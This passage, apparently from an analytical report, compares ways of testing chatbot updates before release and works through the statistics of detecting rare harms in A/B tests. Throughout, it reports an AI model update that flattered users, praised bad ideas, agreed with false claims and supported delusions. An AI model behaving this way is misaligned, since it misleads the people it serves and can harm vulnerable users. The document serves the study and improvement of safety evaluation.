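| Fixed sycophancy prompts | More praise for bad ideas and more agreement with false claims | Flattery that builds up over a long conversation |
| Replayed conversations | A rise in flattery in everyday requests | Flattery that GG already showed, and users' reactions to the new replies |
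| Automated audits | Support for delusions over many turns | Habits that nobody had told the audit to look for |
| Hands-on testing by staff | The change in tone, which some staff did notice | Problems that appear only after weeks of use |
| Opt-in trial | Complaints about over-the-top praise | Harm to people who wouldn't volunteer, or who enjoyed the praise |
| Staged release | Public complaints, while most users still had the old version | Harm that takes weeks to develop |
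| A/B test based on ratings and return visits | Very little, because users preferred the new version | The flattery itself |

The easiest improvement would have been a fixed set of prompts that test for sycophancy. The flattery in the April update was strong enough that even a rough test would probably have detected it. But OpenAI overruled its own testers, so another test would have helped only if the company had been willing to act on a bad score.

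The prompts must also be varied enough, as Anthropic learned when weeks of testing didn't reveal that its word limits for Claude Code made the model perform worse.

### Harms too rare for a small A/B test

The flattery of April 2025 was common, so a small A/B test contained plenty of it and failed because it measured the wrong thing. A rare harm creates a different problem. Suppose an update causes serious harm in 1 in 10,000 conversations. If the new version handles *n* conversations during the test, the chance that none of them contains the harm is

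$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{n}$$

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 37% chance of finding no harmful ones. The company needs to test about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At the same rate, 500 million weekly users with only one conversation each would have 50,000 harmful conversations a week.

One case doesn't show that the update is to blame, because the old version may have caused some harm as well. Suppose the old rate was 1 in 20,000, so that the update doubles it. The number of conversations needed with each version, for an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the 5% threshold, is approximately

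$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(p_1 + p_2)}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.00015}{0.00005^2} \approx 470{,}000$$

This assumes that the company can recognise every harmful conversation without error. In practice it would use an automated detector. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, it flags about 5,000 harmless conversations and 25 harmful ones among 500,000 with the old version. Among the same number with the new version, it flags about 5,000 harmless conversations and 50 harmful ones. The total rises from about 5,025 to 5,050, but two such totals typically differ by about 100 through chance alone.

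Average ratings are even less informative. If 1 in 10,000 users were harmed and all of them switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the share of thumbs-ups would fall by 0.01 percentage points. Some harmed users would not switch, because people who adopt a false belief from a chatbot often rate the conversation highly.

A more efficient method is to test the dangerous situation directly. The overall rate of harm is

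$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{situation}) \times P(\text{bad reply} \mid \text{situation})$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations involves a user with a delusion, and the update raises the chance of a harmful reply in those conversations from 5% to 10%. Across all conversations, this is the same doubling, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 10,000. If the developer writes or collects conversations of this kind, it needs only about 435 for each version to have the same 80% chance of detecting the increase, roughly a thousandth as many as in the A/B test. This works only if the developer thinks of the situation in advance.
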